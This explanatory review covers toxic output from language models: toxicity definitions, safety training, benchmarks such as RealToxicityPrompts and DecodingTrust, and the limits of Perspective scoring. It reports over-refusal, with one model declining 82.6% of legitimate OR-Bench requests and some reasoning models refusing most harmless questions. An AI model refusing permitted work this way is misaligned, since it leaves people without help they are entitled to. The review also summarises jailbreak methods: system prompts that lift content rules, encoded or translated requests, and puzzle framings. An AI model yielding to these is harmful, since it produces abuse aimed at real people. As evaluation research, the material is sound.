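# Toxic output from language models through translation, paraphrase, poetry and letter puzzles

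## Toxic language, refusals and indirect requests

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece according to patterns in the text it learned from. Companies that offer these models as chat assistants train them to refuse certain requests, including requests for abusive messages. But a model may decline to write an insult when asked outright, then write much the same words in a translation, a summary or a poem, or after unscrambling a string of letters. This matters both to people who want to prevent harassment and to people who have ordinary reasons to work with offensive text, such as a moderator who receives a complaint in a language she cannot read.

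### What counts as toxic

Most test sets in this field define toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make people leave a discussion. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2025) traces this wording to a 2018 paper by Lucas Dixon and colleagues. The Perspective API, Google Jigsaw's automatic scorer, uses nearly the same definition and scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used it to build *RealToxicityPrompts*, the test set that started this line of research.

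The definition depends on the likely effect on a reader, so it covers mild jibes as well as threats. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) asked raters about toxicity and four narrower categories: insults, profanity, threats, and attacks on someone's identity. A sentence can easily fit one of these categories but not another. For example, "My foot hurts like hell" is mildly profane but insults nobody, and "You have the wit of a damp sponge" is an insult that contains no swear words.

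Other researchers define toxicity differently, so two studies that both report "toxicity" may have counted different things. The rating instructions in *CausalDetox* (2026) list hate speech, slurs, threats, harassment and similar language, and the damp sponge would probably not qualify. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), which studies a site where programmers share code, distinguishes hostility towards people from harsh words about their code in its definition.

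Even under a single definition of toxicity, whether a comment counts as toxic can depend on what came before it. Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, give the example of a post reading "Keep the hell out", which looks hostile unless the reader knows that the previous post asked for the title of a "hell out" movie. They took 10,000 news comments that ten raters each had already judged in isolation, and had five raters judge each one again with the preceding comment in view. Context lowered the share of raters calling a comment toxic more often than it raised it. The share fell for 24.3% of the comments, rose for 9.6% and stayed the same for the rest. Some of these changes are probably noise, since one dissenter among ten raters is enough to give a comment a nonzero score, while a group of five might include no dissenter.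 When the researchers reduced each score to a toxic or non-toxic label, 94.7% of the labels did not change.

Readers also differ in what they consider toxic. Goyal and colleagues gave 25,500 comments to three pools of American raters: one African American, one LGBTQ, and a control pool of people who identified as neither. On average, the pools barely disagreed. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool, and its difference from the African American pool was not statistically significant. But on about 12% of comments, the mean rating of the African American or LGBTQ pool was at least one point higher or lower than the control pool's on a four-point scale. Of these comments, 71% mentioned an identity group, compared with roughly 49% of the comments on which the pools agreed exactly.

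A rater's beliefs may matter more than their group membership. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 people rate 15 hand-picked posts and then answer questions about their attitudes. The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less offensive they found the anti-Black posts (a correlation of −0.51). Black and white raters differed little on the same posts, with means of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5. More conservative raters were also more likely to find posts in African American English toxic. Fifteen posts is a small sample, but a second study with 571 posts found a similar pattern for racist beliefs. Automatic tools can also reflect English-centric or majority norms and misclassify dialect or reclaimed slurs, according to *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026).

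Berezin and colleagues conclude from findings like these that toxicity is a property of an event, not of a text. In such an event, an audience reads a message in some context, perceives a breach of its norms, and feels stress as a result. Let *v* be the perceived breach and *s* the stress, each between 0 and 1. The toxicity of the event for that audience is then *g(v, s)*, where *g* never falls as either quantity rises and is zero whenever either one is zero. The product *vs* is one candidate for *g*. In their example, someone who reads no Chinese receives a profane message in Chinese and perceives no breach and feels no stress, so there is very little toxicity. It seems to follow that translating the message into the recipient's language turns a nearly harmless event into a toxic one without adding any hostility.

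This definition is hard to apply in a laboratory test that collects thousands of outputs from a model, because there is no audience whose stress anyone could measure. Berezin and colleagues partly allow for this. An evaluator may specify an assumed audience and use an ordinary toxicity scorer to estimate *v* under an assumed context, as long as they state the assumption. The toxicity scores in this literature can sensibly be read this way, as estimates of how rude the words would seem to a typical reader who knows nothing else.

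### From continuing text to refusing requests

A chat assistant begins as a base model, a neural network trained only to continue text. Its developer adjusts the network, using a very large body of writing, much of it from the web, until it predicts well what comes next. This objective does not distinguish toxic text from harmless text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes base models as indiscriminately reproducing the patterns in their training data, often including toxic ones, and shows one treating an instruction as a passage to complete. A base model therefore has no consistent way to refuse. It might respond to a request for an insult with an insult, more requests or a forum moderator's reprimand, depending on which continuation is most likely given the text so far.

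Instruction tuning changes this by training the base model further on pairs of instructions and good responses. In the usual method, described in *Position* (2025), a paper on testing base models, the training signal comes only from the model's prediction of the response. The best-known early case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from its base model GPT-3. As *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes, OpenAI first tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with responses written by contractors. Contractors then ranked alternative outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and a second network, called a reward model, learned to predict those rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly.

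In one of their examples, when asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more story requests in French, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

A model trained to follow instructions may also follow harmful ones, as InstructGPT's toxicity results show. When the prompt told the models to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, it had no advantage. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. Ouyang and colleagues had deliberately let the model carry out harmful requests, and left training it to refuse for later work. Some more recent models still carry out many harmful requests. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), the instruction-tuned model Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of the queries in a benchmark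 of harmful requests, though this figure measures compliance in general, not rude language.

Safety training teaches a model to decline harmful requests or soften its answers to them, which instruction tuning does not. A refusal is a reply that declines to do what the user asked. Developers usually build safety training from the same materials as instruction tuning. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, first tuned models on a mixture that paired harmful requests with refusals and harmless ones with answers. They then made pairs of replies sampled from each model and trained it to prefer a refusal over an unsafe reply when the prompt was harmful, and a helpful answer over a needless refusal when it was harmless. Of the 58,272 pairs they made for one model, 53,184 came from harmless prompts, largely because the tuned model by then seldom complied with harmful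 ones.

Their before-and-after figures suggest how much the later stages of training reduce toxic output. On PolyTox, a multilingual toxicity test on which lower scores are better, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 48.2 and the released instruction-tuned version scored 4.4. Qwen3.5 went from 45.7 to 3.8 and Olmo-3 from 45.9 to 7.0. Apertus-v1.5 is an exception, since its base model already scored 7.9 and tuning barely changed the score. The comparison doesn't show how much each kind of training contributed, because a released model has usually had both.

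Nor is the change free. Over-refusal means declining a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one, and on OR-Bench, a test of it, the first Apertus model went from 2.1% as a base model to 82.6% after tuning. Llama-3.1 rose only to 4.6%, so the cost is evidently not fixed. (Neuwinger and colleagues judged about a fifth of that benchmark's prompts to be harmful after all, so a perfect score would not be zero.)

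Partly for this reason, some developers have moved away from a simple choice between answering and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 by penalizing replies according to how unsafe they were and rewarding whatever help the model could safely give. A model trained this way may partly answer an awkward request, and a study that counts only refusals will miss these partial answers.

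### Three kinds of indirect request

The experiments test safety-trained models with three kinds of indirect request. In a text-processing task, the user supplies a text and asks the model to translate, summarize, paraphrase or otherwise transform it. In a reworded request, the user asks for the harmful content itself but words the request in another style or human language, so it is still readable without decoding. In an encoded request, the user alters the letters or words, so the model must decode the request before it can respond.

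Suppose the harmful content is the remark about the damp sponge, aimed at a neighbour.

| Form | What the user sends | What a model that complies writes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | A plain request for an insult comparing the neighbour's wit to a damp sponge | "You have the wit of a damp sponge" |
| Translation task | The finished insult in French, with a request for an English version | The same insult in English |
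| Verse request | A request for a rhyme on the neighbour's sponge-like wit | A new couplet with the same barb |
| Reversed-letter version | The direct request, with "sponge" spelled "egnops" | The insult, once the model has read the word correctly |

The neighbour could end up reading nearly the same insult in every case. The cases differ in how much of the insult the user supplied and how obvious the purpose of the request was.

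Text-processing tasks are ordinary. Rewriting and summarization together made up about 11% of the customer prompts in a sample that Ouyang and colleagues classified. A model that refused to process any unpleasant text would be of little use to a historian or a court interpreter.

"Translation" and "paraphrase" are both ambiguous here. A user may ask a model to translate a harmful text, or may translate a harmful request before sending it to the model. Neuwinger and colleagues encountered both while building a multilingual safety data set. Well-aligned models tended to refuse to translate or paraphrase harmful prompts, which made the data harder to produce. But some models answered harmful requests more readily when the requests were in another language. Olmo-3.1-32B's attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that yield an output judged harmful, was 0% on the original English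 prompts and 13.7% on the translated ones. Llama-3.3-70B's rate, by contrast, fell from 13.0% to 5.3%. A claim that translation gets past safety training could refer to either practice, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

The line between rewording and encoding is less clear than the definitions suggest. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) group translation with ciphers and altered spellings as ways to obscure a request. They show that Claude v1.3, a 2023 Anthropic model, refused a plain question about vandalism but answered it when it was written in a standard computer encoding. They attribute failures of safety training to competing objectives and mismatched generalization, and classify this failure as mismatched generalization. It still seems more useful to separate rewording from encoding by whether a human reader needs a key, though a request in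 Zulu may be partly a puzzle for a model that knows little Zulu.

### Three outcomes that studies merge

A model that accurately translates the French insult repeats toxicity that the user supplied, while one that writes the couplet creates it. An automatic scorer given only the output may score both the same, even though the rude translation is accurate. Under the policy for judge models (language models that grade other models' outputs) in *Jagged Judges* (2026), direct quotation for analysis is not inherently toxic. Such a rule is hard to apply. The annotators in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) agreed unanimously on only 66% of recordings at the first stage, and had persistent trouble telling a speaker's own hostility from quotation or reading aloud, even when the passage came from the Bible.

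Some cases fall in between. A summary can be harsher than its source, and a translator can choose the cruder of two possible words. Studies need to compare the output with the input to detect this. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to score toxicity both in absolute terms and relative to the prompt. On the relative scale, every model they tested was rated less toxic than expected from the prompt.

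A model can comply with a harmful request without using toxic language, for example by giving polite instructions for vandalism. Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the model gave an on-topic response to the forbidden request, regardless of the response's tone or the quality of its advice. An attack success rate defined this way is a poor measure of how often a model produces insults.

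The two measures can move in opposite directions. When Neuwinger and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned Apertus-8B the first stage of their safety training, its attack success rate on harmful requests across many languages fell from 10.3% to 3.0%, but its PolyTox toxicity score rose from 4.7 to 11.7. For Llama-3.1-8B, attack success fell from 15.9% to 1.7% and toxicity rose from 4.4 to 6.7. The second stage brought both models' toxicity scores back down to slightly above their starting values. Olmo-3-7B showed no rise in toxicity.

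## RealToxicityPrompts and the test sets that followed

RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of about 100,000 half-sentences from the web. A researcher has a model finish each one, then scores the result for toxicity with the Perspective API. Gehman and colleagues built it in 2020 with autocomplete software in mind, and they tested only base models, which had not been trained to refuse. Other researchers have since applied the same prompts and two measures to chat assistants, where the numbers are harder to interpret.

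### Building the set

The sentences come from the OpenWebText Corpus, a collection of English web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Only 2.1% of the documents score 0.5 or more on Perspective's toxicity scale, so a random sample would have contained very little toxic language. Gehman and colleagues therefore divided the scale into four equal bands (0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5 and so on) and took 25,000 sentences from each. They then cut every sentence in half, called the first half the prompt and the second half the continuation, and scored the halves separately. The set has 21,744 toxic prompts and 77,272 non-toxic ones. The average prompt is about 12 tokens long. A token is a word or piece of a word that a model reads and writes as a unit.

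The label "non-toxic" applies only to the half-sentence used as the prompt. About 50,000 of the sampled sentences scored at least 0.5 when whole, but fewer than 22,000 of the prompts did. So at least 27,000 of the non-toxic prompts, more than a third, are openings of toxic sentences. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large suite of tests that adopted RealToxicityPrompts, gives an example: "So, I'm starting to think she's full of". Those words aren't rude, but most readers can guess how the sentence will end, and a model that has learned to predict web text can predict it too.

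Gehman and colleagues gave the prompts to OpenAI's GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and to a model called CTRL in two settings, one for general web text and one for Wikipedia. Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every prompt. The continuations differed because the models picked each token at random from the more likely candidates.

### Two measures of the worst case

Let *N* be the number of prompts and *t(i, j)* the toxicity score of the *j*th continuation of prompt *i*. Expected maximum toxicity takes the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt and averages these maxima over all the prompts:

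EMT = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ maxⱼ *t(i, j)*

Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 scores reaches 0.5.

| Model | Expected maximum, toxic prompts | Expected maximum, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
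| CTRL, web setting | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| CTRL, Wikipedia setting | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

GPT-3's 0.50 for non-toxic prompts is the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25, so the share of its continuations that were toxic could be much lower than half. If every prompt had the same chance *p* of a toxic continuation and the draws were independent, the chance of 25 clean continuations in a row would be (1 − *p*)²⁵. Setting this to 0.50 gives *p* = 1 − 0.50^(1/25), or about 2.7% per continuation. The same calculation for toxic prompts, starting from 0.87, gives 7.8%.

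It is fair to assume that the continuations are independent, because the model starts afresh for each one, but not that every prompt has the same rate, since some are far more provocative than others. If half the prompts drew a toxic continuation every time and the other half never did, the toxicity probability would still be 0.50, but half of all the output would be toxic. So 2.7% is the lowest average rate that fits the published figure, and it is impossible to tell from that figure alone how much higher the true rate was.

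Both measures also rise with the number of continuations, as *Aya Model* (2024), a paper on a multilingual model, points out. If every continuation had the same 2.7% chance of being toxic, the toxicity probability would be 2.7% with one continuation per prompt, 24% with ten, 50% with 25 and practically 100% with 800. These counts all appear in studies discussed below or in a side experiment in *Aya Model*, so a toxicity probability means little without the number of continuations used.

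In the 2020 tests, GPT-3 and GPT-2 had almost identical scores, although GPT-3 has over a thousand times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) as the version of GPT-2 tested. Even without a prompt, every model's expected maximum toxicity score passed 0.5 within 100 attempts. Gehman and colleagues traced this to the training text. In the web collection that OpenAI used for GPT-2, 4.3% of documents scored as toxic, even though OpenAI had filtered out some offensive Reddit forums.

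### Early attempts to detoxify GPT-2

Gehman and colleagues also tried several ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. Its toxicity probability was 0.88 on toxic prompts and 0.48 on non-toxic ones. Blocking a list of swear words and slurs barely lowered these, to 0.81 and 0.43. Training the model further on non-toxic documents worked much better (0.59 and 0.23). PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it generates text, had the lowest figures, 0.49 and 0.17. It took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 for plain GPT-2.

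PPLM's lead may not be real. It was so slow that the researchers drew only 10 continuations per prompt from it, compared with 25 from the other methods. If its published figure of 0.49 on toxic prompts rests on those 10 draws, and every prompt had the same rate of toxic continuations, 25 draws would have given 0.81. If the rates differed, the figure would fall between 0.49 and 0.81, a range that includes the simpler method's 0.59. No method came close to eliminating toxic output. The weak result for word blocking makes sense because a model can be rude without using offensive words.

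Researchers continue to use the same prompts to look for better methods. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses GPT-2 to repeat the original measurements.

### The hardest 1,200 prompts

For 1,225 prompts, each of the five untreated models produced at least one continuation that scored 0.9 or higher. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves. Others were innocuous but contained an opening quotation mark or broke off after a phrase like "full of". Gehman and colleagues marked all of them as "challenging" when they released the data. Many later studies use only this subset, which takes less compute and produces higher toxicity figures.

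Two detoxification studies from early 2026 rely on it. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) uses 1,199 of the prompts, and *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) calls them a stringent stress test. Both papers describe the prompts as designed to bring out toxic text. This is a little misleading, since they are ordinary web sentences that Gehman and colleagues selected after five old models continued them with toxic text.

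The selection affects how to read the best-known use of the subset, *DecodingTrust* (2023), which broadly assessed OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It used 1,200 challenging prompts and 1,200 randomly chosen non-toxic ones. Chat models need to be told what to do with half a sentence, so the user's message asked for a continuation. The system prompt (the standing instruction that a deployer puts ahead of the user's messages) described the model only as a helpful assistant. Each prompt was again run 25 times.

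| Model | Toxicity probability, challenging prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (largest version) | 100% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 31% | 0.3% |

GPT-3 was one of the five models whose failures defined the subset, so its score of 100% was almost inevitable. The fall from 100% to about 31% is therefore a poor measure of what instruction tuning and safety training achieved. The non-toxic column gives a fairer comparison, and the relative improvement there is larger, from 31% to roughly four prompts in 1,200 for GPT-4.

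GPT-3's 31% is surprising because Gehman and colleagues had measured 50% for the same model on non-toxic prompts with the same number of draws. Longer outputs, different sampling settings and changes to Perspective could each have contributed. So even scores for the same model on the same test can't safely be compared across papers.

*DecodingTrust* then changed the system prompt. A system prompt that lifted the usual content rules and encouraged rudeness raised the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from about 1% to 99% for GPT-3.5 and 100% for GPT-4, a much bigger effect than any difference between toxic and non-toxic prompts. Of the paper's 33 such system prompts, the blunt ones worked best on average, especially those that simply told the model to swear. Role-play was less effective. GPT-4's average toxicity scores were about 0.6 when the system prompt hid the aim in another task,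 such as unscrambling words, or had the model answer in the form of a computer program. GPT-4 was generally more toxic than GPT-3.5 under these instructions, which the paper attributes to GPT-4 following instructions more precisely.

*DecodingTrust* also used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write new prompts and kept the most toxic ones, with average toxicity scores of 0.92 and 0.96, compared with 0.76 for the challenging subset. Under the neutral system prompt, these harsher prompts drew less toxicity. GPT-3.5's toxicity probability fell from 32% to 7% on one new set and 13% on the other, and GPT-4's fell from 31% to 17% and 19%. The researchers suspect that the models recognized the more blatant prompts and refused them more often. More toxic prompts generally draw more toxic output from a base model, but past a certain point they may draw less from a chat model.

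### Other languages

The original prompts are all in English. Researchers can extend the test to other languages by either translating the existing prompts or collecting new ones, but each method has a drawback.

*Aya Model* took the first route, using machine translation on 10,000 sentences from RealToxicityPrompts. It cut each translation in half and threw out any prompt that scored as toxic. Across 14 languages, the Aya model and a variant with added safety training both had an average toxicity probability of 8% over 25 draws. By the arithmetic above, that could be as few as one continuation in 300. The safety training made no visible difference here, and the variant's expected maximum toxicity was if anything slightly higher, at 24% against 22%. The models scored worse in German and Portuguese than in other languages, but *Aya Model* warns that this might reflect a bias in Perspective,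 since other researchers had found that it rated German text as unusually toxic.

RTP-LX, which de Wynter and colleagues released in 2024, uses human translations instead of machine translations. In *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) object to both, because machine translation can mistakenly raise or lower a sentence's toxicity, human translation is expensive, and either may miss what counts as an insult in another culture.

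Jain and colleagues built their own set from text that people wrote in each language. They scraped more than 100 million documents and sampled them in the same four bands to get 25,000 prompts in each of 17 languages, or 425,000 in total. They split whole documents instead of single sentences, so their prompts average about 400 tokens, compared with 12 in the original. In nine languages, including Arabic, French and Korean, they could not find enough toxic text, because the builders of their main source had already removed pages containing words on a blocklist. Fewer than one document in 10,000 was toxic. They filled the gap with about 70,000 machine translations, or 16.8% of the set, although they had criticized the practice. The toxicity scores of the originals and the translations correlated at 0.73, which they found reassuring.

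They ran 62 models on a smaller sample of 5,000 prompts per language, with 10 continuations per prompt, and added a third measure, the average of all the scores. The averages ranged from 0.078 for Llama-2-13B-Chat, a safety-trained chat model, to 0.328 for Pythia-6.9B, a base model. Within the Pythia family, whose models share the same training text, toxicity rose with size up to about 2.8 billion parameters and then levelled off. Across base models, size and toxicity were almost uncorrelated (0.015), which fits the near tie between GPT-2 and GPT-3 in 2020.

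Jain and colleagues' main conclusion about language is that toxicity rises as the amount of available training text falls. The figures for GPT-3.5 support this only weakly. Its average score was 0.197 in the languages with the most text, 0.207 in the middle group and 0.216 in the group with the least, but individual scores varied by about 0.2 around these averages. Its toxicity probability rose from 26% to 29% and then fell to 27%. The choice of measure also changes which model looks worst. Among the six multilingual models they compared, GPT-3.5 had the highest average toxicity overall, but the lowest toxicity probability in both the group with the most text and the group with the least. Differences in length make the models harder to compare. GPT-3.5's continuations averaged 524 characters, while those of the model that appeared least toxic averaged only 96. Jain and colleagues suspect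 that this model scored well because its continuations were short and poor.

Translated prompts hold the content roughly fixed, which helps in testing whether the language itself makes a model more toxic. Jain and colleagues give up this advantage. When the Hindi and Dutch prompts come from different web pages, a higher toxicity score in Hindi may come from the model, the scorer or more toxic pages.

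### Prompts from real conversations

Luong, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models*, replaced continuation with requests that people had really made, because almost nobody uses a chatbot by sending it half a sentence from a web page. They called the resulting test set Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity. They describe its prompts as manually crafted, but ordinary users of public chatbots wrote them, and the researchers selected them.

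The researchers began with a public collection of a million conversations with 25 models and looked at the first exchange in each. An automatic classifier flagged 6,571 prompts that had received a hateful reply, whether or not the prompt itself was hateful. The researchers then had five open models answer these prompts and ranked the answers on each of Perspective's six scores, which include insult, profanity and threat as well as overall toxicity. They kept the top 1,000 prompts for each score. The lists overlap, so the final set has 2,546 prompts. Many are jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safety training.

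For comparison, they picked prompts with a similar spread of toxicity from ToxiGen, a collection of 274,186 machine-written sentences about minority groups. The average toxicity of the replies, on a scale of 0 to 100, was far higher on the new set than on the ToxiGen prompts.

| Model | Replies to ToxiGen prompts | Replies to Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 5.3 | 24.4 |
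| Llama2-7B-Chat | 11.8 | 23.0 |
| Orca2-7B | 8.3 | 41.8 |
| Zephyr-7B | 18.5 | 53.9 |

The last three models are among the five whose answers were used to decide which prompts to keep, so their scores on the new set are inflated, as GPT-3's are on the challenging subset. ChatGPT was not used in that final ranking, and its score still rose more than fourfold. Because the prompts were roughly matched for toxicity, the form of the request must account for a good part of this difference.

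Luong and colleagues also found that a model's overall rank poorly predicts how it handles a particular kind of disguised prompt. On 97 prompts that shared one jailbreak template, ChatGPT scored 58.3 and Orca2-7B scored 25.8, where lower is safer. On the full set, ChatGPT was the safer of the two.

*TriEval* (2026), a still newer test, uses neither web sentences nor jailbreaks. Its 30 prompts, written for the test, are plain requests for abusive text in six categories, including personal insults, body shaming and online bullying. A judge model scored four models' responses from 0 to 1. This test is much closer to what worries people about chat assistants, but 30 undisguised prompts can only show whether a model produces abusive text when asked directly.

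### Why continuation is a weak test of a chat model

RealToxicityPrompts measures a base model's ordinary behaviour, because base models routinely finish sentences. A chat model does so only when asked. It may instead decline, comment on the fragment or surround it with bland text, and each of these responses counts as non-toxic. A low score therefore shows that the model did not go along with this exercise, but it is little evidence of how the model would respond to a different one.

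Toxicity rates are also already close to zero, which leaves the test little room to show improvement. On non-toxic prompts, it could barely separate GPT-4 from GPT-3.5, with rates of 0.3% and 1.2%, and those models date from 2023.

In *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026) asked five chat models to continue 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and then to summarize them. The table gives the share of outputs that scored at least 0.5 when the prompt was toxic.

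| Model | Continuing | Summarizing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 5.9% | 3.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3.2% | 18.1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 5.9% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 0.5% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat | 3.2% | 21.3% |

If the sample kept the original proportions, it included about 220 toxic prompts. Qwen2's 0.5% would then be one toxic continuation, and its 17.6% would be nearly 40 toxic summaries. Llama 2's drop would be about five prompts, too few to conclude much from. The other four models produced between four and 35 times as much toxic output from the same input when the task changed.

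The models were told to capture the core of the text without adding, omitting or rephrasing anything, and a faithful summary of an insult will usually contain the insult, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean the models became more abusive. Repetition seems to explain most of the rise, because no model's summaries of non-toxic prompts were toxic more than 0.5% of the time. The experiment does show that a continuation score can't be used to judge a model's behaviour on other tasks.

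The results for GPT-3.5 also show how much the reported rate of toxic output can depend on the test procedure. *DecodingTrust* and Gugg and colleagues both had versions of GPT-3.5 continue toxic prompts from the same collection, but *DecodingTrust* found toxic output on 32% of prompts and Gugg and colleagues on 3.2%. *DecodingTrust* used the hardest prompts and counted a prompt if any of 25 continuations was toxic, while Gugg and colleagues used ordinary toxic prompts and one output for each.

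### Reasoning models

A sharp rise in the continuation score after further training would still be a warning, even though a low score may be weak evidence of safety. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) looked for such a rise by comparing small open reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, with ordinary instruction-tuned ones on the challenging 1,200 prompts. The reasoning models came from three kinds of training: supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples of reasoning; reinforcement learning, which rewards correct or well-formed answers; and distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a stronger one.

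Kini and colleagues report that, under neutral system prompts, toxicity rose from 17.72% in the instruction-tuned models to 41.93% after supervised training and 31.37% after reinforcement learning. After distillation it was 20.28%. These percentages are average Perspective scores multiplied by 100, not shares of toxic outputs. The 17.72% is an average over all five instruction-tuned models, although each kind of training involved a different selection of them.

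Kini and colleagues also give scores for every model, from which it is possible to average only the relevant baselines.

| Training | Average score, matched baselines | Average score, reasoning models | Outputs scoring 0.5 or more, baselines | Outputs scoring 0.5 or more, reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on reasoning traces | 24.0 | 41.9 | 19.0% | 41.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 9.7 | 31.4 | 7.1% | 30.1% |
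| Distillation | 20.0 | 20.3 | 15.0% | 14.1% |

On this comparison, the rise is larger for reinforcement learning than for supervised training, contrary to the headline numbers. Distillation shows almost no change on average, but individual models moved a lot in both directions. A distilled model based on Qwen fell from 32.6 to 15.7, and one based on Llama rose from 8.1 to 19.7.

Reinforcement learning itself probably did not cause the rise. One of the three models in that row, DeepScaleR-1.5B, scored 23.6 against a baseline of 11.9. But its developers applied reinforcement learning to a different model, the distilled DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which scored 23.3 in Kini and colleagues' tests, so reinforcement learning added 0.3 points. The other two models are sibling releases of their baseline, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, not later versions of it, so the gap in scores reflects everything the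 developer did differently.

The supervised comparison is cleaner, because the three models in it do descend from their baselines, and all three became more toxic. Telling them explicitly not to produce toxic content made almost no difference (an average of 40.9, compared with 41.9 under the neutral prompts). Telling them to be toxic had less effect than expected, and the 7-billion-parameter model scored 47.2 under those instructions, below its baseline's 57.4. In a separate test of moral judgment, Kini and colleagues counted these supervised models as refusing 83% of short, harmless questions, up from 0.5% for the instruction-tuned models. These results look more like those of models that no longer follow instructions than like new hostility. Possibly some outputs discussed the toxic prompt at length and scored badly for repeating it, although Kini and colleagues say that they scored only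 final outputs and not the reasoning before them.

Kini and colleagues offer a more general explanation, which they call behavioural drift. For the three 1.5-billion-parameter models, they measured how far the probabilities of different responses had moved from those of the instruction-tuned model. With toxic prompts and a neutral system prompt, the drift was 474 for the supervised model and about 350 for the other two, compared with 23 for ordinary instruction tuning of the base model. The supervised model was also the most toxic, scoring 40 compared with about 23 for each of the others. They describe this analysis as diagnostic, not causal, and three models are too few to establish a relationship. None of the models in the audit had more than 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the much larger reasoning models behind current assistants have changed in the same way.

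## How toxic output is scored, and where the scores mislead

Researchers who collect thousands of outputs rarely have people read them all. They send the text to Google Jigsaw's Perspective API, which produced most of the toxicity figures so far, or ask another language model to grade it. Both methods make mistakes, probably more often on translations, verse and scrambled letters than on ordinary prose.

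### What a Perspective score means

Jigsaw trained Perspective on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. Perspective's documentation, as quoted in a GitHub discussion, describes the score as the probability that a reader would find a comment toxic. "You are an idiot" might score 0.8, meaning eight readers in ten would call it toxic. On this reading, the score doesn't measure severity, so a mild jibe that everyone finds rude should score higher than a veiled threat that half its readers miss.

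Gehman and colleagues also treated the score as a probability. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, because Jigsaw normalized the scores on a data set in which half the comments were toxic, and few real collections look like that. In an even mix, a score of 0.8 would mean that toxic comments with that score outnumber non-toxic ones by four to one. If only 2% of a collection is toxic, non-toxic comments outnumber toxic ones by 49 to one overall, so the same score implies a probability of 4/(4 + 49), or about 7.5%. (This assumes that the toxic and non-toxic comments otherwise resemble the ones Jigsaw used.) The usual cut-off of 0.5 is therefore a convention, and a text that passes it may still be more likely to be non-toxic than toxic.

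RealToxicityPrompts compared Perspective's scores with ratings by three of its own researchers on 100 web documents and 100 passages written by GPT-2. The ratings agreed with Perspective 88% of the time on the web documents, with a correlation of 0.83, and 80% of the time on GPT-2's passages, with a correlation of 0.65. Squaring the correlations shows that Perspective's scores account for 69% of the variation in the human ratings of web text, but only 42% for GPT-2's text. Both samples were small, and the check covered no translations, poems or replies from a chat assistant.

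Some of Perspective's errors are systematic. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because it named an identity. Hartmann and colleagues cite later studies in which Perspective scored African American English, reclaimed slurs, and replies objecting to hate speech too high. It also missed much of the hate directed at marginalized groups.

Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, so it would miss an insult in the last verse of a long poem. This limit is not in its published documentation. It affects chat assistants because they tend to write at length. In Jain and colleagues' multilingual tests, GPT-3.5's continuations were slightly longer than 501 characters on average, so the ends of many may have gone unscored.

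### Retraining and closure

Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 29 to filter training data and 50 to study online discussion. Another 83 tested it or compared it with other classifiers, and the remaining 18 were critiques.

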